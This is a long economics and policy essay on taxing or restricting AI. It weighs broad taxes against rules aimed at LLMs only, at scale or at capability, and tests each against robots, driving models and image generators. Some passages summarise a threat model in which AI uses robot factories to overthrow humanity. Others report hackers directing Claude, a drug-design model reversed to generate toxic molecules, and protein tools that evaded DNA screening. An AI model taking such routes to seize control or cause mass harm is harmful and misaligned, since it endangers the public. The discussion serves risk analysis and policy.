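The lasting loss differs by industry, so the safest industries should adopt the new technology first. Even they should wait if it is only slightly better than the old one, because they would be risking a permanent loss for a small gain.

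In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman put the chance that the technology is dangerous at 20%. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to include lesser disasters. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. It does damage worth one to five times an industry's output, and half the industries using the technology can't switch back to the old one, which improves by 2% a year. The table shows the results of their formula for two rates of improvement in the new technology.

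| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance that the technology is dangerous | Industries that should have switched if it improves 2.6% a year | Industries that should have switched if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| **20** | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| **30** | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| **40** | 3% | 78% | 30% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years at the slower rate of improvement and almost 60 at the faster one, because in this model a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, and an industry that can't switch back suffers that growing damage indefinitely. Delaying adoption by a few years sacrifices little by comparison, since most of the benefits lie far in the future.

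The result holds only if the damage would be large. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the value of what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner. If this is true of warehouse robots or image generators, the model doesn't support treating them as cautiously as a technology that could cause a catastrophe.

Without intervention, companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they ignore some of the harm they would do to others. A tax can correct this if the government sets a different rate for each industry. A single rate can work perfectly only if the industries that would do the most harm to society would also suffer the most themselves. In that case, the most dangerous industries are already the most hesitant, and the tax only has to slow everyone down. Otherwise, industries adopt in the wrong order, and a single rate can't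 change that. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A single rate might delay both a disinformation tool and a harmless scheduling program, but the disinformation tool could still come first.

They also consider a simpler rule, under which the government bans the technology in the most dangerous industries until a set date and leaves other industries alone. In their model, some version of this rule always improves on doing nothing, and combining it with a uniform tax generally works better than either alone. The government would still need some idea of which industries were most dangerous. A broad tax requires less knowledge, which helps when officials know very little.

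The model is a better guide to harm from using AI than to harm from developing it. If the danger came from training a frontier AI system or a developer's own experiments, keeping the system out of warehouses would do little to prevent a disaster. In the model, people also learn about the danger at the same speed however few industries use the technology. If they can only learn by using it, they will learn less during a long delay. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this second problem and warn that the right values for their example are extremely uncertain. The model gives a reason for some caution about powerful AI, but its figures of 40 and 60 years shouldn't be treated as a schedule.

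### Making companies pay afterwards

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) assumes the opposite, that people discover harm mainly by using a technology. In its model, researchers choose between two technologies, either of which might turn out to be harmful. Gans compares four policies: banning research on a technology, banning its use, taxing its use, and making its makers and users pay for any harm after it occurs. The government can impose a ban or a tax only once there is evidence of harm.

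In this model, liability is always at least as good as a tax, and a tax is at least as good as a ban on use. A ban on research ranks last because it prevents improvements but lets people keep using the harmful version. Liability does best because it affects decisions before anyone knows whether a product is harmful. If a product has a 30% chance of doing $10 of harm, a company that expects to pay for the harm will treat the product as costing an extra $3 today. A tax that begins only when officials have evidence would add nothing to the cost until then. Liability can also apply to every AI product with little collateral slowdown, because a company whose product is harmless never has to pay.

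However, liability can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected bill is $100 million. It will therefore take account of only 1% of the harm. A bad enough catastrophe might also leave no court to enforce the liability. Liability is therefore better suited to crashes, warehouse injuries and deepfakes than to the catastrophes that most worry people who fear frontier AI. If the harm is so large that no improvement in the technology could make up for it, Gans's own results change and the case for a ban is stronger.

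Developers and regulators may also disagree about the risk. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) argue that corrective taxes can't fully solve the problem then, because the regulator doesn't know what each developer believes. They propose that the regulator decide whether to release a system immediately or test it first in controlled conditions, and use the results of any test to release or withdraw it. This could spare an ordinary image generator the delay that a more worrying system would face, but the regulator would have to look at each system, which is much more work than collecting a tax.

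For job loss, the government could instead adjust a broad tax as evidence comes in. Choi and Connell, in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, note that nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or mostly make them more productive. In their economic model, a policy designed for one possibility does great damage if the other turns out to be true. They propose taxing automation when real wages (wages after inflation) fall and subsidising it when they rise. Of the policies they compared, only this one brought gains in both cases.

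Under the plan, the government would first give machinery and labour equal tax treatment, then add a national sales tax on the use of AI. An independent body would set the rate according to changes in real wages or unemployment caused by AI. The rate could be negative, whereas the House bill's tax rises with unemployment but never becomes a subsidy.

This seems sensible as insurance against being wrong about jobs, but wages also fall for other reasons, such as a recession. The independent body would have to separate these causes, even though economists still disagree about how industrial robots affected employment decades ago. The rate would also be the same for every product in any given year. If robotaxis were putting drivers out of work while chatbots raised office workers' pay, average wages might rise and the government would subsidise both. The rule wouldn't protect against a catastrophe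 either, because wages could keep rising until it happened.

### Do safe products speed up dangerous ones?

So far, the catastrophic harm from robots has been set at zero. Some people would object that robots that could never cause a catastrophe themselves might still contribute to one, for example by bringing in money for research or giving a dangerous AI system a way to act in the world. If so, the value in the formula should be above zero. It could also be below zero, if robot makers mostly take chips and engineers away from more dangerous projects. The table below returns to the second case, where LLMs do $10 of harm an hour and robots are three times as responsive.

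| Indirect harm from an hour of robot computing | Best single rate | Share of the possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|
| **−$2** | $1.00 | 4% |
| **$0** | $2.50 | 25% |
| **$2** | $4.00 | 57% |
| **$4** | $5.50 | 82% |

A small indirect harm from robots makes a broad tax much more worthwhile. If robots do a fifth as much harm as LLMs, the broad tax captures more than half of the possible gain instead of a quarter. Even a $10 tax on everything is better than no tax once the harm from robots exceeds about $3.33. The case for a broad tax therefore depends heavily on how much safe products contribute to dangerous ones, which they might do in several ways.

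Companies that make robots, self-driving cars and image generators all buy AI chips, which encourages chip manufacturers to build more factories. Over several years, this could make chips cheaper for frontier developers. In the short run, however, factories can make only so many chips, so a robot maker's order may leave fewer for everyone else. Data centres buy far more AI chips than robot makers do, so robots probably have little effect on chip supply either way.

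Profits from a safe product can pay for frontier research, but only if the same company does both or its investors move the money. A frontier developer that sells an image generator by subscription can spend the income on its next model. An independent robot maker can't fund frontier research this way, and Waymo used Alphabet's money for years instead of adding to it. This is more a reason to consider who owns a product than to tax every robot.

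Research ideas can pass between fields, although so far robotics seems to have borrowed more from language models than the other way round. *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, a memo by Sexton from the think tank Third Way, reports that some people consider AI with a body necessary for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. If they are right, slowing robotics would also slow the most powerful AI. But language models have learned to program and do difficult mathematics without bodies, which counts against the idea that dangerous abilities require robots.

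World models may link robots and image generators to dangerous AI more directly. A world model predicts how a scene will change, such as what a robot's camera will see if its arm pushes a box. Engineers can use one to train a robot in simulation, where mistakes don't damage anything. Some of the same methods generate video, so work on image and video generators could also improve world models. A general-purpose system that could predict the results of its actions might make better plans, including harmful ones. This route is plausible, but there is no good estimate of how much it has contributed.

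The most serious version of the argument concerns what an advanced AI could do with robots. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how robot factories might build more and better robot factories. They expect AI systems to direct human workers at first, followed by fully automated factories and perhaps eventually nanotechnology. They argue that, other things being equal, faster growth of this kind would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many ways of doing so involve controlling new physical infrastructure. The new factories would also produce more energy and computing power, which would speed up AI development.

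However, they expect this to start later and go more slowly than an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. This is partly because building a factory takes longer than improving software. Robot technology, whose efficiency doubles perhaps every one to four years, also improves more slowly than the technology behind AI. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

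*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses U.S. government records of what industries buy from each other to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, compared with every few decades now. The estimate assumes that machines do all the work and doesn't show that they will. The forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, similarly argues that the analysis shows such an explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is.

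Even if both analyses are right, they don't clearly support a tax on today's robots. Binder argues in AI Frontiers that once AI can do people's mental work, it will be fairly easy to build the machines it needs for physical work. In that case, delaying warehouse robots by a few years now might hardly matter, because a much more capable AI could soon make up the lost time. Davidson and Hadshar's first stage also needs no new robots, because people would do the physical work. A tax on robots would be more useful if robots were slow to develop even with advanced AI, since the existing stock of machines and factories would then limit what the AI could do.

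The argument is about general-purpose robots that can assemble other robots, so it applies much less to robotaxis and image generators, which can't build anything. Someone who takes this risk seriously has a reason to give factory robots a positive value in the formula, but the value for robotaxis and image generators should be close to zero unless research on them helps in other areas.

### Where would the researchers and money go?

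Supporters of a targeted policy reply that if a government taxed or restricted only the dangerous kind of AI, some of the researchers and investors who left it would move to safer kinds. A tax on all AI gives them no such reason to move.

The formula so far has ignored this movement. Suppose that in the second case, half of the LLM activity that a targeted tax discourages turns into robot activity. Under a broad tax, LLM use then falls by only half a million hours for each dollar, because the tax also makes robots more expensive and people have less reason to switch. The best single rate falls from $2.50 to about $1.67, and the share of the possible gain it achieves falls from 25% to 8%. Diversion matters less in the first case, where a broad tax was a better choice to begin with, and the same amount of switching reduces the share only from 75% to 69%.

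There is some historical support for diversion. Gans gives the examples of leaded petrol and freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. When governments restricted them, companies switched to unleaded petrol and less harmful refrigerants, which regulation had already encouraged scientists to improve. But in each case, the replacement did the same job for the same customers. A warehouse robot doesn't do the same job as a chatbot, so a company that loses access to a good chatbot won't necessarily buy a robot instead.

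Researchers may be more flexible than customers. Someone who trains language models could probably learn to train vision-language-action models, and investors can move their money even more easily. In Gans's model, a ban on one technology sends all the researchers to the other, but only because the model assumes a fixed number of researchers and two technologies. Real researchers could also move to another country, join a company the rules didn't cover, or leave AI. The model contains no data on AI researchers, so we can't use it to estimate how many would do each.

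It may also be easier to redirect a technology early than late. Gans describes how the United States chose light-water reactors for its nuclear submarines, and private companies then used the same design for power stations. Heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs and were probably safer, but they fell behind as investment in light-water reactors and experience with them grew. LLMs could become similarly hard to displace, since so many companies have already built their products, chips and skills around them.

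There isn't good evidence on the size of either effect in AI. The claim that safe products contribute to dangerous ones is based mostly on reasoning about the future, while support for diversion comes from a model and a few older technologies. Surveys of where AI researchers go when they change jobs, or of how companies spend their profits from robots and image generators, would help measure both effects.

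The two arguments are also hard to combine. If robots would give a dangerous AI the means to build things, a policy that moves thousands of LLM researchers into robotics makes that problem worse. Moving them into medical imaging would avoid this.

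## Could a policy target large language models alone?

A tax or ban that covered only LLMs would be much narrower than most of the proposals described so far. Mark Cuban's token tax on large LLM providers comes close to this. The narrower scope suits people who fear catastrophe, because the dangers they cite most often are cyber attacks, help with making weapons, and AI systems that automate AI research. All three involve much reading, writing and programming, which LLMs do well and laundry-folding robots don't do.

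There is some evidence for each danger. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations, and estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work. In May 2025 the company added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological or other weapons. The same month, Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve, a programming system built on its Gemini language models, had found a way to cut Gemini's own training time by 1%. These are the companies' own accounts, but there are no comparable reports about warehouse robots or self-driving cars.

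Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* compares special taxes on AI tools to taxing inventory software in the 1980s. The comparison is a weak argument against a tax meant to prevent a catastrophe, because inventory software couldn't help anyone make a weapon.

An LLM-only policy would address harms other than catastrophe less well. It might protect translators and call-centre workers, but it would do little for taxi drivers. It would also miss many sexual deepfakes, because people can make them with image generators that aren't LLMs. Even if lawmakers wanted only to prevent catastrophe, they would have to decide what counts as an LLM, including whether to count the many robots, cars and image generators that now contain part of one.

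### Four degrees of dependence

A product can depend on LLMs to four degrees:

- It has no connection with an LLM.
- Its developers use an LLM only while building it, for example to label pictures or to invent scenes for a simulator.
- Its own model contains an LLM's weights, which are the numbers that training sets, or started from them.
- A single model both holds a conversation and does the task.

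Vision-language-action models, which control many of the newer robots, usually start from an LLM's weights. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American robotics company Physical Intelligence built one that can fold laundry, peel vegetables and operate an espresso machine. The process has six main steps.

1. Google trains a language model, Gemma 3, to predict text.
2. Google adds a vision encoder, a smaller network that turns pictures into lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside words. After training on pictures and text together, the result is a vision-language model, which can answer questions about what a camera sees. Physical Intelligence starts from a version with four billion weights.
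3. People operate robot arms by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the commands to the motors. Annotators describe each stretch of the recording, such as "open the fridge door". Physical Intelligence also uses failed attempts and videos of people doing chores, and labels the robot recordings for speed, quality and mistakes.
4. Engineers attach an "action expert", a second network with 860 million weights that produces movements. It starts with random movements and refines them step by step, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture.
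5. They train the two networks on the recordings. Training makes the recorded movements more probable, given what the robot has just observed and what somebody has told it to do. The action expert can use the vision-language model's internal signals, but its errors don't alter that model, which learns from a simpler task of predicting movements written as tokens. This makes the larger network's training more stable.
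6. The finished model receives camera images and an instruction, and produces a short sequence of movements. The robot often carries out only the first part before the model looks again and produces a new sequence.

The training in step 5 maximises the average of log p(a | o, c), where a is the next sequence of movements, o is what the robot has recently observed, and c is the instruction and other context. LLM training has almost the same form, with the next word in place of a and the preceding words in place of o and c.

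More than four-fifths of the finished model's weights started as Gemma 3's weights, which contain knowledge that robot recordings lack. Understanding AI's *How transformer-based networks are improving self-driving software* describes an example from RT-2, an earlier Google robot model made in a similar way. When researchers told the robot to move a banana to Germany, it put the banana on a German flag. The robot recordings probably contained no German flags, but the web pictures used to train the original model almost certainly did.

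### Robots

Many robots don't use an LLM. A welding arm that repeats a programmed movement doesn't, and neither do some robots that learn. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares six robot models. One of them, ACT, is a small model that learns a task from human demonstrations and contains no language model.

Most of the other models in that comparison do contain a language model. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 uses a Google vision-language model with three billion weights. Nvidia's GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots released in March 2025, has 2.2 billion weights, more than half of them in a vision-language model. The vision-language model interprets the scene about ten times a second, while a separate network produces movements much faster. Nvidia left the vision-language model unchanged when it trained the next version, GR00T N1.5, on robot data.

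These models already do some useful work. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) let Physical Intelligence's robots practise while people corrected some of their mistakes. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled how much work a robot finished in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another assembled boxes that a factory used for its packaging. A rule covering every product that contains LLM weights would apply to these robots, although neither task involves weapons or hacking.

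π0.7 would be even harder to separate from other kinds of AI. While the robot works, a second model of the same design writes its next instruction in words. An image generator then draws what the scene should look like a few moments later, so that the robot can see, for example, how to grip a handle. Restrictions on image generators could therefore slow this robot too.

Google's robots depend most heavily on LLMs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a planning model and an action model. If somebody asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the planning model can look up the weather forecast and include a rain jacket. The action model then generates short notes, such as "move the gripper to the left", before it moves the arm. The planning model keeps all of Gemini's general abilities, including writing code and searching the web, so it is a general-purpose LLM. An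 earlier paper, *Gemini Robotics* (2025), showed that Gemini 2.0, which can also be used as a chatbot, could control a robot by writing code, with no training on robot movements.

### Self-driving cars

Waymo's cars carried passengers without a driver well before ChatGPT existed. Waymo's older software used separate models for jobs such as spotting pedestrians and reading traffic lights. Its engineers later adopted the transformer, the network design behind most LLMs, to predict what other road users would do. The resulting network resembles an LLM but learned from traffic instead of text, and Understanding AI explains that it produces tokens that stand for movements such as "turn 5 degrees left".

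Waymo has also tried turning an LLM into a driver. In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Gemini on driving records, writing nearly everything except the camera images as text. The model receives the images, a command such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions. It can then give a pedestrian's position as [9.01, 3.22], describe the planned maneuver, and list the car's next positions as pairs of numbers. EMMA did well on standard planning tests, but it remained a research project, couldn't use laser or radar sensors, and needed more computing than conventional driving models.

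Waymo's current system uses an LLM for a smaller part of the job. According to *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network combines camera, laser and radar readings for quick reactions. Another, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this model can suggest turning round. Both networks are too large for the car, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate them, a process called distillation. The smaller system has the same structure, which suggests that the car carries a compact vision-language model.

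Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that vision-language models are too slow to control the car from moment to moment and are weak at judging space, so they only give the car "hints". If Waymo had to remove them, its cars could probably still handle ordinary traffic. They might do worse when a police officer directs cars by hand after a crash, one of Waymo's examples of where the hints help.

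Other companies want a single network to do the whole job. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, and quotes a Waymo executive saying that these "end-to-end" systems didn't meet Waymo's safety standard. Waymo would benefit if regulators agreed with him. An end-to-end network isn't necessarily an LLM, because it can learn entirely from driving. However, Wayve's LINGO-2, which drove on London streets in 2024 and explained its actions in English, was essentially an LLM.

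Nvidia's Alpamayo models produce both text and driving paths. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language model that generates a written explanation of the situation and a second network that plots the car's path. The larger *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), released in August, has 32 billion weights in its vision-language model and 2.3 billion in the network that plots the path. It can also answer questions about a scene and label other companies' driving videos.

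A car company doesn't have to put Alpamayo in its cars, however. IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) describes the first models as teachers, from which developers distil smaller models for the vehicle. If the smaller model contains no language model, the LLM was only a development tool, and an inspector who examined only the finished car wouldn't find it. *Alpamayo-R1* cites a project called DiMA that distilled a vision-language model into a driving system without a language model.

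### Image generators

A typical image generator has a diffusion network, which removes the noise, and a text encoder, which turns the user's words into numbers. The first Stable Diffusion, from 2022, used an encoder that had learned to match pictures with captions and couldn't write a sentence. Newer generators use much larger encoders. FLUX.2, which the German company Black Forest Labs released in November 2025, interprets requests with a vision-language model of 24 billion weights from the French developer Mistral.

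The company soon showed that one LLM can easily be swapped for another. When it released smaller versions of FLUX.2 in January 2026, it used encoders from Alibaba's Qwen family instead. Doing without an LLM is harder, but it may not ruin the pictures. Stability AI tested Stable Diffusion 3 with and without its largest text encoder, which came from a Google language model. People liked the look of both sets of pictures equally often. Without the encoder, the model followed requests slightly less well and was noticeably worse at spelling words inside pictures.

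Some chatbots make pictures themselves. In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, so the model that answered questions also produced the images. Google had offered developers something similar in Gemini about two weeks earlier. An LLM-only tax or ban would cover these image generators, but not an older diffusion model that could make the same sexual deepfakes.

Nvidia's *Cosmos 3* (2026) goes further and combines language, images, video, sound and movement in one model. One set of weights handles reading and writing, and another produces pictures, video, sound and movements, but the two exchange information at every layer. Nvidia trained versions of it further to make an image generator and a robot controller. At the time, the first ranked top among open image generators and the second ranked top among robot policies. Nvidia also built Alpamayo 2 Super on the language part,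 and Nvidia (2026) has since shown developers how to use the Alpamayo family to guide robots. If a law classed Cosmos 3 as an LLM, it could affect the image generator, the robot controller and Alpamayo 2 Super.

### What an LLM-only tax or ban would do

A tax would have little effect on products whose developers use LLMs only as tools. The training data for Alpamayo 2 Super include about 3.7 million written explanations of driving decisions. If an LLM wrote all of them, using 10,000 tokens for each at $5 per million tokens, they would cost $185,000, and a 20% tax would add $37,000. That is a small amount for a company that also needs 115,000 hours of driving video.

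A ban would matter more. Paying people to write the explanations, at five minutes each and $20 an hour, would cost about $6.2 million. Nvidia could easily afford this, but a start-up might have to use fewer explanations. The ban would not affect cars already on the road, because they would contain no LLM.

The effect of an LLM-only policy on products that contain LLM weights depends on how their makers got the weights. Physical Intelligence can download Gemma for free, so a tax on LLM sales would add nothing to the cost of its robots unless lawmakers assigned a value to free models, as the House bill tries to do for employers that cut jobs. If lawmakers banned the release of new LLMs, robot makers would still have their existing copies, so their robots would keep working but would not get later improvements. Only a ban on using LLM weights would force them to rebuild the robot's model.

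Rebuilding may be easier than it sounds. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a robot model, DreamZero, from a video generator instead of a vision-language model. It predicts the next moments of video and the movements that would produce them. On real robots, it made more than twice as much progress as leading vision-language-action models on new tasks or in new surroundings. The researchers argue that models learn how things move from video, whereas they mostly learn what things are from captions.

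DreamZero is a promising alternative, but it has 14 billion weights, nearly three times as many as π0.7, and the researchers had to make it 38 times faster before it could control a robot in real time. The results also come from Nvidia researchers testing their own model. DreamZero still needs a text encoder to understand instructions, and the video generator it started from uses one derived from a language model. A robot maker could replace the encoder with a fixed list of commands, which might be enough in a warehouse but not in a home.

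For cars, the evidence on the value of language is less direct. In *Alpamayo-R1*, the version that wrote out its reasoning planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than one that only plotted a path. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. But this comparison measures the effect of the written reasoning, not necessarily of the underlying language model, so removing the language model entirely could reduce performance by more or less than these figures suggest.

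A policy aimed only at large language models would most affect products that use one model for both conversation and the task. A developer could replace GPT-4o with a diffusion model to make pictures, but users could no longer refine a picture through the same kind of conversation. A maker of robots that plan with Gemini would need a separate planning program, and older programs are worst at planning unfamiliar tasks.

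| Dependence on LLMs | Examples | Tax on LLM sales | Ban on using LLMs | How to replace the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Welding arms, Waymo's older software | No effect | No effect | Nothing to replace |
| **Only in development** | Driving models distilled into a system with no LLM | Slightly higher costs | Slower development, but finished products still work | Pay people to label data, or use smaller models |
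| **LLM weights inside** | π0.7, GR00T N1, FLUX.2, probably Waymo's current cars | Little effect if the weights are free | The developer must change the product | Start from a video model, or use a simpler text encoder |
| **One model for conversation and the task** | Gemini Robotics' planner, GPT-4o's image generation, Alpamayo 2 Super | A direct rise in cost if the developer buys the model | The product stops working | Build separate systems and accept some lost abilities |

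### Legal definitions

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" instead of LLMs. Such a model must show "significant generality" and be able to do a wide range of different tasks competently. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a simpler test. A model normally counts if its developer used more than 10²³ FLOP to train it and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. (The Act presumes "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties, only at a hundred times that amount.)

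The Commission acknowledged that image and video generators usually have a narrower range of uses than language models. It still classed them as general-purpose models, in line with the Act's preamble, which treats flexible generation of text, sound, images or video as typical of such models. It excluded models that do only a narrow job, however much computing went into them. These include models that only forecast the weather, play chess or transcribe speech, even though transcription produces text.

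The test would exclude some well-known products. Stability AI's paper on Stable Diffusion 3 reports that training the largest model took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, half the threshold. A common estimate of a language model's training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Google trained the four-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 on about four trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, just below the threshold. Physical Intelligence built π0.7 on that version of Gemma 3. The resulting model mainly produces movements, which aren't on the Commission's list.

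Under the guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model normally takes on the duties of a general-purpose model's developer only if its changes use more than a third as much computing as the original training. A robot maker that adapted a very large model would probably stay well below this threshold, while one that spent months retraining a small model might not. The basic duties are mostly paperwork, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, so they burden a company far less than a ban would.

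This definition suits a law with several purposes, including copyright and deepfakes. A tax meant only to prevent a catastrophe shouldn't copy it without changes, because the tax would then cover large image generators that add little to that risk. China's 2023 rules on generative AI have the same problem because they cover public services that generate text, pictures, sound or video. Both definitions leave out most robots.

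Defining an LLM by its method would work badly. A rule based on predicting the next token in a sequence would cover Waymo's traffic model and Evo 2, a model of DNA from the non-profit Arc Institute, although neither can write a sentence. It would miss Gemini Diffusion, which Google demonstrated in May 2025 and which writes text by removing noise, as an image generator does.

The next table shows how four possible tests would treat five kinds of model.

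| Test | Chatbot | Diffusion image generator | π0.7 | Alpamayo 2 Super | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicts the next token** | Usually | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| **Contains weights from a language model** | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Can write about many subjects** | Yes | No | No | Possibly | No |
| **Meets the EU's simpler test** | If large enough | If large enough | No | Unclear, because its main use is driving | No |

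Testing whether a model can write about many subjects comes closest to what people who fear catastrophe want. This test covers chatbots and spares most image generators and robots. It would still cover the planning model in Google's robots, which seems right because that model can also write code and search the web.

### Relabelling

A developer might try to avoid an LLM tax by calling its model something else. Nvidia accurately describes Cosmos 3 as a "world model", but the model can also answer questions in writing. Another company could use the same label for a model that customers bought almost entirely to write software. If that company earned $10 billion a year from LLMs, avoiding a 3% tax on that revenue would save it $300 million a year, so it could spend heavily on lawyers to defend the label.

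If a policy defined an LLM as a model trained mainly on text, developers could avoid it in another way, by adding other kinds of data. A model trained on ten trillion tokens of text and then eleven trillion tokens of video would no longer meet the definition, though it might write as well as before. Counting training data can mislead even when nobody is trying to avoid a tax. Nvidia lists more than a billion images and less than a billion tokens of text in the training data for Alpamayo 2 Super, but that model started from another one that could already read and write.

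A developer could also disconnect the part of a model that writes. Physical Intelligence did this with π0 for ordinary engineering reasons, and the resulting robot model couldn't produce text. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) got text out again by copying π0's language-related weights into the Google model it came from, which still had its writing part. A company could therefore sell a powerful LLM as a "robot model" and let customers restore its ability to write, although the result doesn't show that the restored text was any good or that π0 is dangerous.

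A regulator could close this gap by testing what a model can do after modest retraining, whatever the developer calls it. The regulator would need access to the weights and staff who could run the tests. A simpler policy would cover every model derived directly or indirectly from an LLM. This would be hard to evade, but it would also cover the laundry-folding robots and many image generators, which an LLM-only policy was meant to exempt.

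Developers would evade small penalties differently from large ones. Few would make a chatbot worse to avoid a 3% tax, but many would change how they describe it. A developer facing a ban might redesign the model completely. If the law covered only next-token prediction, a diffusion model that writes text would be an obvious choice.

### Dangerous models that aren't LLMs

An LLM-only policy would also miss some systems that could contribute to a catastrophe, most clearly biological and chemical design tools. These models learn from DNA, proteins or molecules, and scientists use them to look for new medicines.

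In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had reversed the goal of a model that normally avoided toxic molecules. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of them, and a design is much less dangerous than the chemical itself, but a tax on LLMs would not have covered the model.

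Biological tools have since become more capable. In September 2025 scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used the Evo family of DNA models to design complete viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. These viruses can't infect people. As a precaution, Evo's developers left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the training data, but someone else might not.

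In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that protein-design tools could rewrite known toxins so that DNA suppliers' order-screening software often failed to recognise them. The team worked with the suppliers to improve the software, but the improved software still missed about 3% of the redesigned toxins that seemed most likely to work.

Supporters of an LLM-only policy could reply that these design tools are useful mainly to experts with a laboratory, whereas an LLM can guide a beginner through each step. LLMs can also operate the design tools and explain the results, so restricting LLMs might reduce the danger from both. This is a good argument for starting with LLMs, but an LLM-only policy wouldn't help against an expert who needs no guidance. It also wouldn't affect the attack drones described earlier, because software can steer a drone into a target without a language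 model.

Governments can cover biological tools with a separate rule. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if training used more than 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A rule like this would affect medical research but not robots, self-driving cars or image generators. The biological model Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so its developers would have had to report it despite the precautions they took with its data.

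## Could a policy target capability, scale or developer instead?

A rule covering every model built from an LLM would apply to robots that fold laundry but miss some tools that can design toxins. A government that wants to prevent a catastrophe could instead regulate models by how much computing went into them, what they can do, or who made them. All three approaches spare most robots, self-driving cars and image generators, but each misses some dangerous models.

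### Scale

Policies usually measure scale by training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers, reduce any it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers who exceed it must publish a report when they release a new model, and the largest must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

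Officials can apply a compute threshold before anyone has used the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that training compute correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type. The most compute-intensive models also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold exempts small developers. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators could also track the scarce chips and electricity that big training runs need, and use them to roughly predict how capable the next model would be.

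Few robots or image generators come close to either threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, had found 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, and none was a dedicated image generator. Three were video generators (OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3), but Epoch AI guessed their training compute from the quality of their videos and the computing power the companies had. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, except for Stable Diffusion 3, where the figure is Stability AI's own.

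| Model | Use | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU threshold | Share of California's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable Diffusion 3** | Images | 5 × 10²² | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| **π0.5** | Robots | 6.1 × 10²² | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| **Helix** | Humanoid robots | 8.8 × 10²² | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| **Meta's Movie Gen** | Video | Just under 10²⁵ | Just under 100% | Just under 10% |
| **GPT-4o** | Conversation and images | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% | 38% |
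| **Grok 4** | Conversation | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5,000% | 500% |

According to Epoch AI, the largest models for robot manipulation typically use about 1% as much training compute as frontier models. Even 1% of Grok 4's training compute would be only half the EU threshold.

Driving models are harder to place because companies such as Waymo and Tesla don't publish their training compute. Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 Super has about 34 billion weights. By the formula used earlier for Gemma 3, it would roughly reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after training on about 49 trillion tokens. Alibaba says it trained its Qwen3 language models on about 36 trillion tokens. A driving model built on an LLM could therefore come close to the threshold, mostly because of the LLM's earlier training on text.

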